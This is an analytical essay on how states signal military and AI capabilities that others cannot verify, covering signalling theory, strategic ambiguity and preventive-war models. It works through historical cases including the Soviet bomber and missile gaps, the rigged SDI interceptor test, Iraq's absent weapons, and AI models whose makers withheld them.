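A display that nobody can check deters others only if it is easier for capable states to stage than for weak ones. The economist Michael Spence made the same point about education in 1973. Employers can treat a degree as evidence that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. A test flight meets this condition, but an expensive parade doesn't, because the parade costs about the same whether the missiles are real or hollow.

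In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it takes on a burden immediately, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, for instance by making a public vow that voters will remember. Moving troops to a border does both. Fearon was writing about how states show they are willing to fight, and these signals are less useful for proving that they are able to. A leader who vows to fire a missile risks their reputation if they don't, but the vow is weak evidence that the missile exists.

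Robert Jervis, another political scientist, had distinguished signals from indices in 1970, and his distinction fits capability claims better. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has an agreed meaning, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest state. An index, such as a radar track, is something observers believe is too closely tied to the capability for the claimant to fake. Jervis warned that a claimant who learns which indices its opponent watches can try to manipulate them, as a forger could manipulate the shadows in the Hwasong-17 film.

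### Why a capable claimant may offer little proof

A display that bluffers can't copy would help show that a state's capability is real, but it may also help the opponent defeat that capability. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) discuss what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an opponent learns about them. For example, a cyberattack that disables missiles before launch may fail as soon as the enemy repairs the weakness it uses, whereas a tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

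In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. After a spy ring later revealed the secret, the Soviet Union developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

Many scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Robert Axelrod, for example, thought a new weapon was most useful as a surprise in war, according to *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024). *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a state in a long peacetime rivalry may instead gain more from impressing its opponent every year than from surprising it in a war that may never come. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability when the state has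 other ways of doing the same job and the opponent is unlikely to respond effectively.

A simple inequality captures this trade-off. Let V be the political gain from revealing, M the military value of the capability, r the probability that the opponent finds a countermeasure, and u the share of M that the state could not replace. Revealing pays if

V > r × u × M

Suppose M is 100 and V is 20. If the opponent has an 80% chance of finding a countermeasure and the state could replace only a tenth of what it lost, the state would lose 72 on average by revealing its secret, so it should keep it. If the opponent has a 30% chance and the state could replace 70%, the average loss is only 9, so the state should reveal it.

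Green and Long give an example of each kind. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme meant to disrupt command of Soviet forces, including nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if it had learned of them, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983 the American government published intercepted radio traffic after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner. Other sources could supply similar intelligence, and changing the codes and procedures would have been difficult for a slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy. The United States could therefore expose Soviet lies about the attack without sacrificing much intelligence.

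The main evidence in the 2020 article is a long case study of how the United States hunted Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Green and Long say it confirms their predictions. The United States did not hide everything. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official statements that these submarines were targets. But those statements revealed only the intention, and a navy that was bad at finding submarines could have made them too.

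Evidence of this kind is limited because historians can study only the secrets that somebody eventually revealed. Public knowledge of CANOPY WING, for example, comes from East German intelligence sources. If other states kept their secrets better, their decisions are missing from the record.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state doesn't have to choose between revealing a capability and concealing it. It can show that it can hit a ship from hundreds of miles away and still withhold the technical details. Green and Long had already allowed for this in 2017, when they recommended deception as a way around the trade-off between revealing and concealing. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could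 counter them. This suggests that the partial disclosure had done little damage by then, but it doesn't suggest that the disclosure had deterred anything. Green and Long say only that it may have.

Holmes also points out that forces can't practise properly with a weapon that hardly anyone is allowed to know about, so a hidden weapon may perform badly in war. The inequality leaves out this military drawback of secrecy. Impressions can also differ from ability. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while American ships had better weapons hidden in their hulls, so an audience that judged by appearance would have been more impressed by the weaker fleet.

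David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised a different concern, the spread of technology, in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Revealing a capability can affect more than the opponent it is meant to impress, because others may try to match it, as they did with Google's secret circuit.

A state may even want its opponent to react. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) describes how a partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money countering a capability it only half understands. A bluff could have the same effect, so this motive doesn't help an observer tell whether the capability is real.

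Missing proof is therefore only weak evidence to an outsider against a claim about a fragile capability. If only 20% of states with such a capability would ever prove it, a capable state is 80% as likely as a bluffer to offer no proof. An outsider who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true would lower that to about 8% after seeing no proof, which is still enough to deter the island attacker.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

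Green and Long wrote about long rivalries. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS built a formal model of a crisis between two states and identified three situations in which it makes sense to reveal a secret weapon.

In the first case, a state is much stronger than its opponent realises. Revealing the weapon corrects the opponent's mistake and replaces a riskier step, such as sending a fleet. In the second, the two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling because it thinks it is losing. Revealing a new weapon may make the gamble look worse and allow time for talks. In the third, a state has fought badly in another war and displays new technology to repair its reputation.

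Jensen and colleagues expected in December 2024 that Russia would show off more new weapons than the United States in the coming years, because its army had performed poorly in Ukraine. Ten months later, Russia announced within a few days that it had run both the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon torpedo on nuclear power. This fits the prediction, but Putin had already presented both weapons in 2018, so the setbacks in Ukraine can't be the whole explanation.

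The model is less helpful when the audience can't check the display. All three situations require the opponent to notice the weapon and raise its estimate of the other side's strength. A state with no new weapon would also benefit if its opponent raised that estimate, particularly if the state's army had just performed poorly. An opponent who knows that a claimant badly needs to look strong should therefore expect more bluffs from it. The CSIS report gives no equations for the model, so readers can't work out how many bluffs there could be before its conclusions no longer held.

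### Deliberate ambiguity

Some states neither display a weapon nor prove that they lack one. This looks like a mistake, because if strength is easy to prove, silence suggests weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a small game. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell the difference launches a minor attack. The game then adds an AI system that can detect and prove the defender's strength or weakness and is meant to protect the defender. Whenever the defender is strong, the system proves it and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence to mean weakness, so a weak defender suffers a major attack instead of a minor one. The system can't avoid this by promising to stay silent in both cases, because it would break the promise whenever the defender was strong.

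*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains why silence doesn't always have this effect. In the model, a small power may secretly try to build advanced weapons and can refuse inspections that would reveal without error whether it succeeded. The leader of a big power may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power seems weak enough. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is dangerous and might, for instance, share the weapons with terrorists.

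An armed state may keep quiet because revealing its weapons can provoke an attack. If armed states normally refuse inspections, one that reveals its weapons looks suspicious, because a dangerous leader has the most to gain if the display works. The big power may then attack a state that it would have left alone. Since armed states may stay silent, unarmed states can do the same without revealing their weakness. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and cite Israel, which has such weapons, and Iraq, which no longer had them by the late 1990s.

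An invented example shows how this affects the decision to build weapons. Suppose an attack reduces the small power's payoff by 100 if it is unarmed and by 60 if it is armed. Trying to build weapons reduces its payoff by 6 and succeeds half the time. There is a 50% chance that the big power's leader is a dove, a 45% chance that the leader is an opportunist and a 5% chance that the leader is a hawk.

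If inspectors reveal everything, both opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed small power, so it expects to lose 50. Only hawks attack an armed one, so it expects to lose 3. Weapons are therefore worth 47, and a 50% chance of getting them is worth 23.5, so the small power will give up 6 for that chance. If nobody can see inside, the weapons don't change the chance of an attack, but they reduce the damage from one by 40. A 50% chance of having them is then worth 20 times the probability of an attack, so giving up 6 makes sense only if that probability is above 30%.

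Ambiguity can thus take the place of weapons, and the big power may benefit because the small power is less likely to arm. The small power must still arm sometimes, or opportunists would infer from its silence that it had no weapons, and attack. Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big-power leader prefers ambiguity only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they are very expensive, the small power won't build them even under inspection, so the big power might as well know. If they are cheap, the small power will probably build them even without inspection.

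Doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed, when proof would have stopped them. So ambiguity can help the big power while hurting the state that practises it.

### What else the opponent must believe

The 5% threshold assumes that a claimant who has the missile will certainly use it. Holmes quotes Henry Kissinger's view that deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence if any of these is zero. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the missile is real, but that a neighbour who had it would fire it only 30% of the time. The chance of being hit is then 3%, which is below the threshold, so the attacker goes ahead. For the same reason, a terrible weapon is poor protection against small provocations, since few governments would expect a nuclear strike over a fishing boat.

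The opponent must also be safer if it holds back. Say the missile again has a 10% chance of being real, and the neighbour would fire it 80% of the time if attacked. An attack is then worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 190, or −6, so holding back is better. But if the neighbour would fire the missile 40% of the time even if it isn't attacked, holding back carries a 4% chance of losing 190, which is worth −7.6. Attacking is now the less bad choice, even though the threat of retaliation is the same.

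The opponent must also be able to comply. A government can't meet a demand it doesn't understand, or restrain a militia it doesn't control. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* takes similar conditions from the economist Thomas Schelling: the opponent must understand the threat and find it credible, and the threat must endanger something the opponent values.

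A frightened opponent may also decide to attack while it still can. Suppose a display raises the probability that two opponents assign to the missile from 2% to 10%. The first opponent, the island attacker, expects to gain 6 by attacking at 2% (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 190). At 10%, it expects to lose 10, so the display deters it.

The second opponent doesn't want the island, but it fears that it would one day lose 200 to a real missile. It can destroy the missile programme now in a raid, at a loss of 10. If it sees a 2% chance that the missile is real, the expected loss from waiting is only 4, so it leaves the programme alone. At 10%, the expected loss is 20, so it attacks. Both opponents change their decisions at 5%, but in opposite directions.

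Baliga and Sjöström call an opponent like the second a "tough dove" because it would never attack an unarmed state but might attack an armed one. A raid makes sense only if it would work. If the missile is ready and well hidden, an attack may cause the loss that the opponent fears. Claiming to be close to having a weapon can therefore be more dangerous for the claimant than claiming to have one. Baliga and Sjöström likewise suggest that a state may be vulnerable when it has completed some but not all of the steps towards a powerful weapon.

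### Cyber and AI capabilities

Cyber capabilities fit Green and Long's case for secrecy well, because an opponent who learns about a software flaw can often repair it easily. Retaliation is also harder to threaten when the victim may not know who attacked. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only an unreliable clue about who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder too. The model doesn't include displays, but a display of cyber power can leave this problem unsolved, because a state may prove that it can retaliate without proving that it would know who attacked.

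Much of the published work on AI deterrence concerns how states might react to fear of a rival's progress. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project rather than let it produce a superintelligence, and that knowing this would deter each side from racing ahead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* replies that this depends on states knowing how far their rivals have got, which is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. Without that knowledge, a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

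Even a true and fully believed display could raise or lower the danger of a technology race, depending on what it showed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, both states compete less if a disclosure reveals that one is far ahead, but they compete harder and take more risks if it reveals that they are close.

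*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States could do if rivals feared that AI would give it overwhelming power. It would need to prove that it does not intend to use this power to threaten their survival. The paper finds that sunk costs, one of Fearon's two signals, work badly for this purpose. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to a restrained state. An aggressive state wants to avoid the war just as much, and it also expects to gain 500 later by dominating its rivals. It will therefore spend at least as much as the restrained state would, so rivals cannot tell from the spending which kind of state they face.

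Tying hands could work in principle, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than the 500. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary, or that other countries could punish a state that had become so powerful. They think it more promising for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, though the assets would still have to be worth more than the gain from aggression. A new government might also have different intentions from the one that made the promise.

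Reassuring rivals is easier if they are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 40% chance that AI can give any state such power, a 50% chance that the United States will then get it first, and a 30% chance that the United States would use it against the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 6% chance of all three, just above the 5% at which the second opponent attacked. Reassurance that lowers the 30% to 20% brings the combined chance down to 4%. Patell and Guest argue that modest measures might then be enough to prevent a war, even though they would fail against a rival who was certain that the United States would gain such power and use it against them.

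By contrast, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios and judge preventive war over AI unlikely. They think a state with a monopoly on human-level AI would be more likely to attack to keep it than its rivals would be to attack to prevent it. If so, a country that announced it was catching up might be in more danger than the leader.

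A government's public signals also compete with what companies announce. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by the company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A company that advertises a dangerous model to customers or investors may therefore raise a foreign government's estimate of American strength, even if nobody in Washington decided to send that signal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) advises the United States to state publicly which attacks on its AI industry it would not tolerate, while keeping its possible responses and its sources of intelligence secret. Even if the government does this, companies may not time their announcements to fit its statements.

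*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it would be very risky for either to attack the other's data centres. Policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are also likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief would protect a claimant from a preventive attack, but it would also stop the claim from deterring anyone.

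## What unchecked displays have done in practice

In the mid-1950s the United States had few ways of finding out how many Soviet bombers could reach it with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its bases and factories, but it flew aircraft over Moscow on public holidays, and Western attachés counted them.

### The bombers of 1955

A single Bison, NATO's name for a new Soviet four-engine jet bomber, flew over the May Day parade in 1954. In April 1955 observers saw as many as ten at once in rehearsals for the next parade, according to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper prepared for President Eisenhower's National Security Council. American analysts had expected only 50 to be in service by mid-1957. After the sightings, the US Air Force inferred that at least 17 already existed and calculated that Soviet factories would build 247 by the end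 of 1957.

That summer's Aviation Day display made matters worse. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's history of its work on Soviet forces, the same ten Bisons apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Some aircraft in any air force are always under repair, and with the usual allowance for these, 20 in the air implied a fleet of up to 40. The ten were probably the only Bisons that existed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) instead describes ten bombers of two types passing over six times.

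The estimate of 40 came from two separate doublings. The Soviet Union caused the first by flying each bomber past twice. The Americans then doubled the count themselves, because they did not consider that a government might put its whole fleet in the air for the occasion. This second doubling would have misled them even if each bomber had flown past only once.

In March 1956 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons by mid-1959, along with 300 Bears, propeller-driven heavy bombers that had also appeared in 1955. Two years earlier it had expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

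The forecasters admitted that they lacked the evidence to estimate the future bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us", so they reasoned from what Soviet leaders would need. They expected the leaders to want the ability to strike American nuclear forces and, because missiles would not be ready in time, to put a substantial effort into bombers. This argument would have produced a high forecast without any air show. The forecasters also noted that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it had decided to do by the late 1950s.

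The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made five flights over the Soviet Union between 20 June and 10 July 1956. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, its photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that there were already almost 100 Bisons. But photographs of airfields couldn't show how many bombers factories would build in the next three years, and the forecasts took until 1958 to come close to reality.

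By then the United States had already reacted. The campaign for more American bombers intensified after the 1955 show, according to Arms Control Wonk, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. The campaign had begun before the show. In January 1948 a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. But the show gave its supporters a number to cite, and the United States went on to build 744 B-52s. If the fly-past was meant to make the Soviet Union safer, it seems unlikely to have worked.

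### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet missile claims contained more truth. In August 1957 the news agency TASS announced that an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) had flown successfully, and within weeks the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many it had.

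On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June treated the start of mass production as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret CIA history.

Two months later, a panel of outside experts found better evidence in Soviet missile tests, which American sensors could detect regardless of what Khrushchev said. The panel had counted ten tests by November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July, but by late August it had counted only 15 more. It concluded that the Soviet Union was proceeding deliberately rather than rushing.

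This inference about pace was sound, but the number of tests is weak evidence of how many missiles a government intends to deploy. The panel still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles. The intelligence agencies then approved their own forecast in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter compared it with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
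|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason for this error. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and the analysts took this as a sign that it would deploy the missile widely. They could have made much the same forecast without reading Khrushchev's speeches. The SS-6 was in fact too cumbersome, so the Soviet Union had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), another CIA study, lists Soviet deception as one cause among several, alongside secrecy, poor collection, biased analysis and the real success of the tests.

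Officials with the same evidence also chose different figures. The US Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range, while the Air Force, which would receive most of the money for new American bombers and missiles, preferred the high end and later went beyond it. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified a Soviet ICBM launch site. There may have been hardly any, but the United States had looked at very little of the Soviet Union and could have missed them.

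In 1959 the secretary of defense told Congress that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union would probably build rather than what it could build. Senators suspected that somebody had changed the method to get a more convenient answer. The new method was better, but its estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960.

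American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. In early September 1961, the agencies' estimates for the middle of that year still ranged from "a few" Soviet missile launchers to 125, according to a CIA memorandum published by the State Department. Later that month, new evidence led the agencies to settle on 10 to 25, with only the Air Force dissenting and insisting on about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces this estimate, explains that analysts had positively identified launch sites in the field for the first time. They now knew what a site looked like and had good coverage of more than half of the regions where others were likely.

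Even the corrected estimate was at least two and a half times the true figure of four. Its forecast for mid-1963 was much more accurate. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers, and there were 91.

The September estimate still credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Someone in Bonn who heard that the missile gap was a myth and concluded that the Soviet missiles were also a myth would have made a dangerous mistake.

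### What the missile bluff won

Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin, an enclave inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to accept his terms. Parkinson and Potter write that this campaign "withered away" in the face of NATO's united response, even though he was making his boldest missile claims at the time and Americans were ready to believe them.

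Khrushchev tried again in 1961. In June the Americans still estimated that he had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, so they believed the bluff, but the Western powers stayed in West Berlin anyway. They did not try to stop East Germany from building the Berlin Wall in August, but Khrushchev hardly needed ICBMs for that, because Soviet troops already controlled the ground it stood on.

On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his latest deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Mahnken says that Kennedy, by deciding to reveal what he knew, called Khrushchev's bluff. The speech made it harder for Khrushchev to repeat his threats, but it came too late to have caused his retreat on 17 October.

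The best argument for the bluff is that it gave the Soviet Union time when it had almost no ICBMs, and cost far less than deploying hundreds of clumsy SS-6s. There is some evidence that American beliefs about the size of the Soviet missile force mattered. In September 1961, as US estimates of that force were falling sharply, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff sketched a plan for a small surprise strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The plan made sense only if there were few targets. Kennedy did not adopt it, and nobody has shown that he or Eisenhower would have attacked if they had known the truth earlier. The Soviet Union also had bombers, missile submarines and the ability to destroy much of Western Europe, which gave Washington ample reason for caution even without the ICBMs it wrongly believed existed.

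But after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. By 1967 it had 1,054 land-based ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Khrushchev's boasts were not the only cause of this build-up. Sputnik was real and would have alarmed Americans whatever he said, and the United States kept building long after September 1961, when its leaders knew they were ahead. But the boasts helped commit the United States to forces that the Soviet Union then spent years trying to match.

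Many historians also think this shortage of ICBMs was one of Khrushchev's reasons, along with protecting Cuba, for secretly sending shorter-range missiles there in 1962. On balance, the bluff seems to have done the Soviet Union more harm than good, since its benefits are conjecture and its harms include the additional missiles the United States put in silos in response.

### A deception that the United States planned

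In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests, called the Homing Overlay Experiment, to show that it could destroy a nuclear warhead in space by steering an interceptor into it. The first three interceptors missed. After the fourth test, in June 1984, the Army announced a direct hit. By then President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a much larger effort to develop defences against Soviet missiles, and its supporters welcomed the news.

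Nine years later, the New York Times reported that four unnamed former Reagan administration officials said the project's managers had rigged the 1984 test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they also claimed that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering SDI. Eugene Fox, a retired general who had commanded the Army's missile defence work, replied that the test had "complete scientific integrity", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* (1993).

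Congress asked its audit office, the GAO, to investigate. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed. In the first two tests, the Defense Department had intended to make a near miss look like a hit to impress the Soviet Union. The plan did not affect the result of either test, and the department dropped it before the third.

Some of the deception equipment remained on the target afterwards, which may help to explain the later suspicions. But the auditors found that it had not interfered with the interceptor. The data from the fourth test were consistent with a collision, and the collision destroyed the target, not an explosive charge. The interceptor had guided itself with its own infrared sensor, not by following a beacon.

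Fox was therefore right that the hit was genuine, but the Army had made it easier by making the target more visible in infrared, because it was unsure how well the sensor would perform. GAO considered this reasonable for an experiment, but the department had not told Congress about it. The test showed that the interceptor could hit a target its sensor could easily detect. It was weaker evidence that the interceptor could hit a real warhead, which an attacker would try to make hard to detect.

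The department had never told Congress about the deception plan either. Soviet analysts and American legislators were watching the same tests, so a faked hit would have fooled both unless someone had secretly briefed the legislators. Mahnken, who recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities that don't exist, wants senior officials to weigh the risks of each disclosure. One of the main risks is that a legislature will fund a weapon because of a deception meant for an adversary.

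The deception can hardly have influenced Moscow through tests that visibly failed, and any influence the fourth test had came from a real hit. The stronger claim, that fear of SDI drove Soviet spending, has some support in a Soviet defence official's records, which Podvig examines in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. But most of their projects were older, and the defence industry was using SDI to argue for money it already wanted.

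Soviet experts were also sceptical early on. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 the government had turned to cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and missiles whose engines burned out sooner, but it did not implement the main package. Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and did not bring the end of the Cold War closer.

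His evidence concerns the initiative as a whole and can't isolate the effect of one test. It does include a case in which a test clearly mattered, but that test was of a real weapon. Two weeks after the second American trial of an aircraft-launched anti-satellite missile in 1984, the Soviet government ordered a similar weapon of its own.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq reversed the usual roles by officially denying that it had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By 2003 the denial was true, but the United States, its most powerful opponent, did not believe it.

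Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to disarm under inspection. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in secret, without keeping proof that would satisfy the inspectors, and lied about its past programmes. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed with the nuclear finding.

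After the March 2003 invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. In its final report, which Charles Duelfer published in 2004, the team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein had hoped to revive some of these programmes once sanctions ended.

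Duelfer's team also tried to explain why Saddam had acted as if he were hiding banned weapons when he had none. It concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran, the enemy he feared most, to remain unsure whether he had the weapons. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Some of his own commanders had believed Iraq had the weapons until he told them shortly before the war that it did not.

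On this account, Saddam's display had two audiences, and he could not reassure one without exposing himself to the other. Iran did not attack between 1991 and 2003, but it probably would not have attacked even if it had had no doubts about Iraq's arsenal. It had lost hundreds of thousands of people in the war of 1980 to 1988 and had little desire for another, and American forces were stationed all around the Gulf.

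The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that Saddam was bluffing deliberately. In a 2020 article based partly on captured Iraqi records, she argues that the regime's earlier lies had trapped it. Admitting them might bring punishment, but continuing to hide them looked like proof of guilt, and officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate. Saddam's statement to the FBI supports the bluffing account, but he made it later, as a prisoner, and it let him present a disaster as a strategy. Both explanations may be partly right, and inspectors who were refused entry to a site could not have told them apart.

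It is also unclear how much the ambiguity contributed to the war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made President George W. Bush's government far less willing to tolerate a possible threat. Some of the evidence that persuaded it had nothing to do with Saddam's behaviour. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

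By March 2003 inspectors had been back in Iraq for more than three months. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported on 7 March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. A government that wanted to settle the question could have waited for more inspections, so uncertainty about the weapons can't fully explain the invasion. But the uncertainty did make it much easier to persuade people to support the war, and Bush would have needed a different argument if Saddam had given inspectors full access in 1998.

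### Two AI models that their makers held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Outsiders got a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, along with selected samples of the full model's output. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the most famous sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, from ten tries. Many developers have since disclosed less about how they chose their samples.

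Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. Two recent Brown University graduates also published their own copy of the full model in August, and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November.

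It reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full model's articles were also only slightly more credible than those of the version half its size that was already public. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave them average credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively. The full release therefore counted against the fear that this model would flood the internet with convincing lies, but it provided little evidence about the general warning. Fluent machine-written spam and fake reviews did become common after later models made them much better and cheap to produce.

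GPT-2 also gave people a reason to doubt Anthropic's caution in April 2026, when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped create GPT-2. The comparison deserved a little weight because it showed that sincere people in the field could be too cautious. But OpenAI had warned about what people might do with a text generator, whereas Anthropic was reporting flaws that its model had already found.

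American financial authorities acted before outsiders had verified the claims. Within days of the announcement, news organisations reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of several of the largest US banks to a meeting about the risks from the model. Britain's AISI had not yet published its first results, and the exploit benchmarks did not come out until late May.

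The officials could justify this even if they thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating. A meeting takes little time or effort, and banks benefit from patching their software faster whether or not a new model exists. The officials also had better information than the public, because one large bank, JPMorgan Chase, was among Anthropic's 11 launch partners and could try the model on its own systems. Later tests confirmed much of the claim about exploits. The early response would have been reasonable even if they hadn't, just as a general can sensibly move air defences on a 10% chance that a missile is real.

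Congress's reaction to the Bisons was harder to reverse. A bank can stop holding extra meetings when a threat proves smaller than it feared, but a bomber fleet takes years to build and gains factories, bases and supporters in Congress. Whether a display was honest therefore matters less when the precaution it prompts is easy to undo.

### Washington's answer to Russia in October 2025

On 26 October 2025, Russia announced that its Burevestnik missile had flown for 15 hours. President Trump showed little sign of fear. He said the next day that Putin should end the war in Ukraine instead of testing missiles, and that the United States didn't need such a range because it had a nuclear submarine off Russia's coast.

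On 29 October Russia announced that it had tested its Poseidon torpedo. Within a day Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. The Kremlin quickly pointed out that neither Russian test had involved a nuclear explosion. On 2 November the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions either. Three days later Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should prepare for its own nuclear tests.

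Within two weeks, announcements about two delivery vehicles had turned into a dispute about exploding warheads. The timing suggests that the Russian displays contributed to Trump's order, and that testing a nuclear-powered missile was confused with testing a nuclear bomb. But Trump gave other reasons too. In an interview that aired on 2 November, he accused several countries, including China, of testing in secret, and he had posted his order shortly before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping.

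The accuracy of Russia's claim that the Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km played no visible part in any of this. Trump did not challenge the figure, and his answer about the submarine would have been the same if the missile had flown half as far, because the missile's range does not affect what American submarines can do.

### Experiments and missing cases

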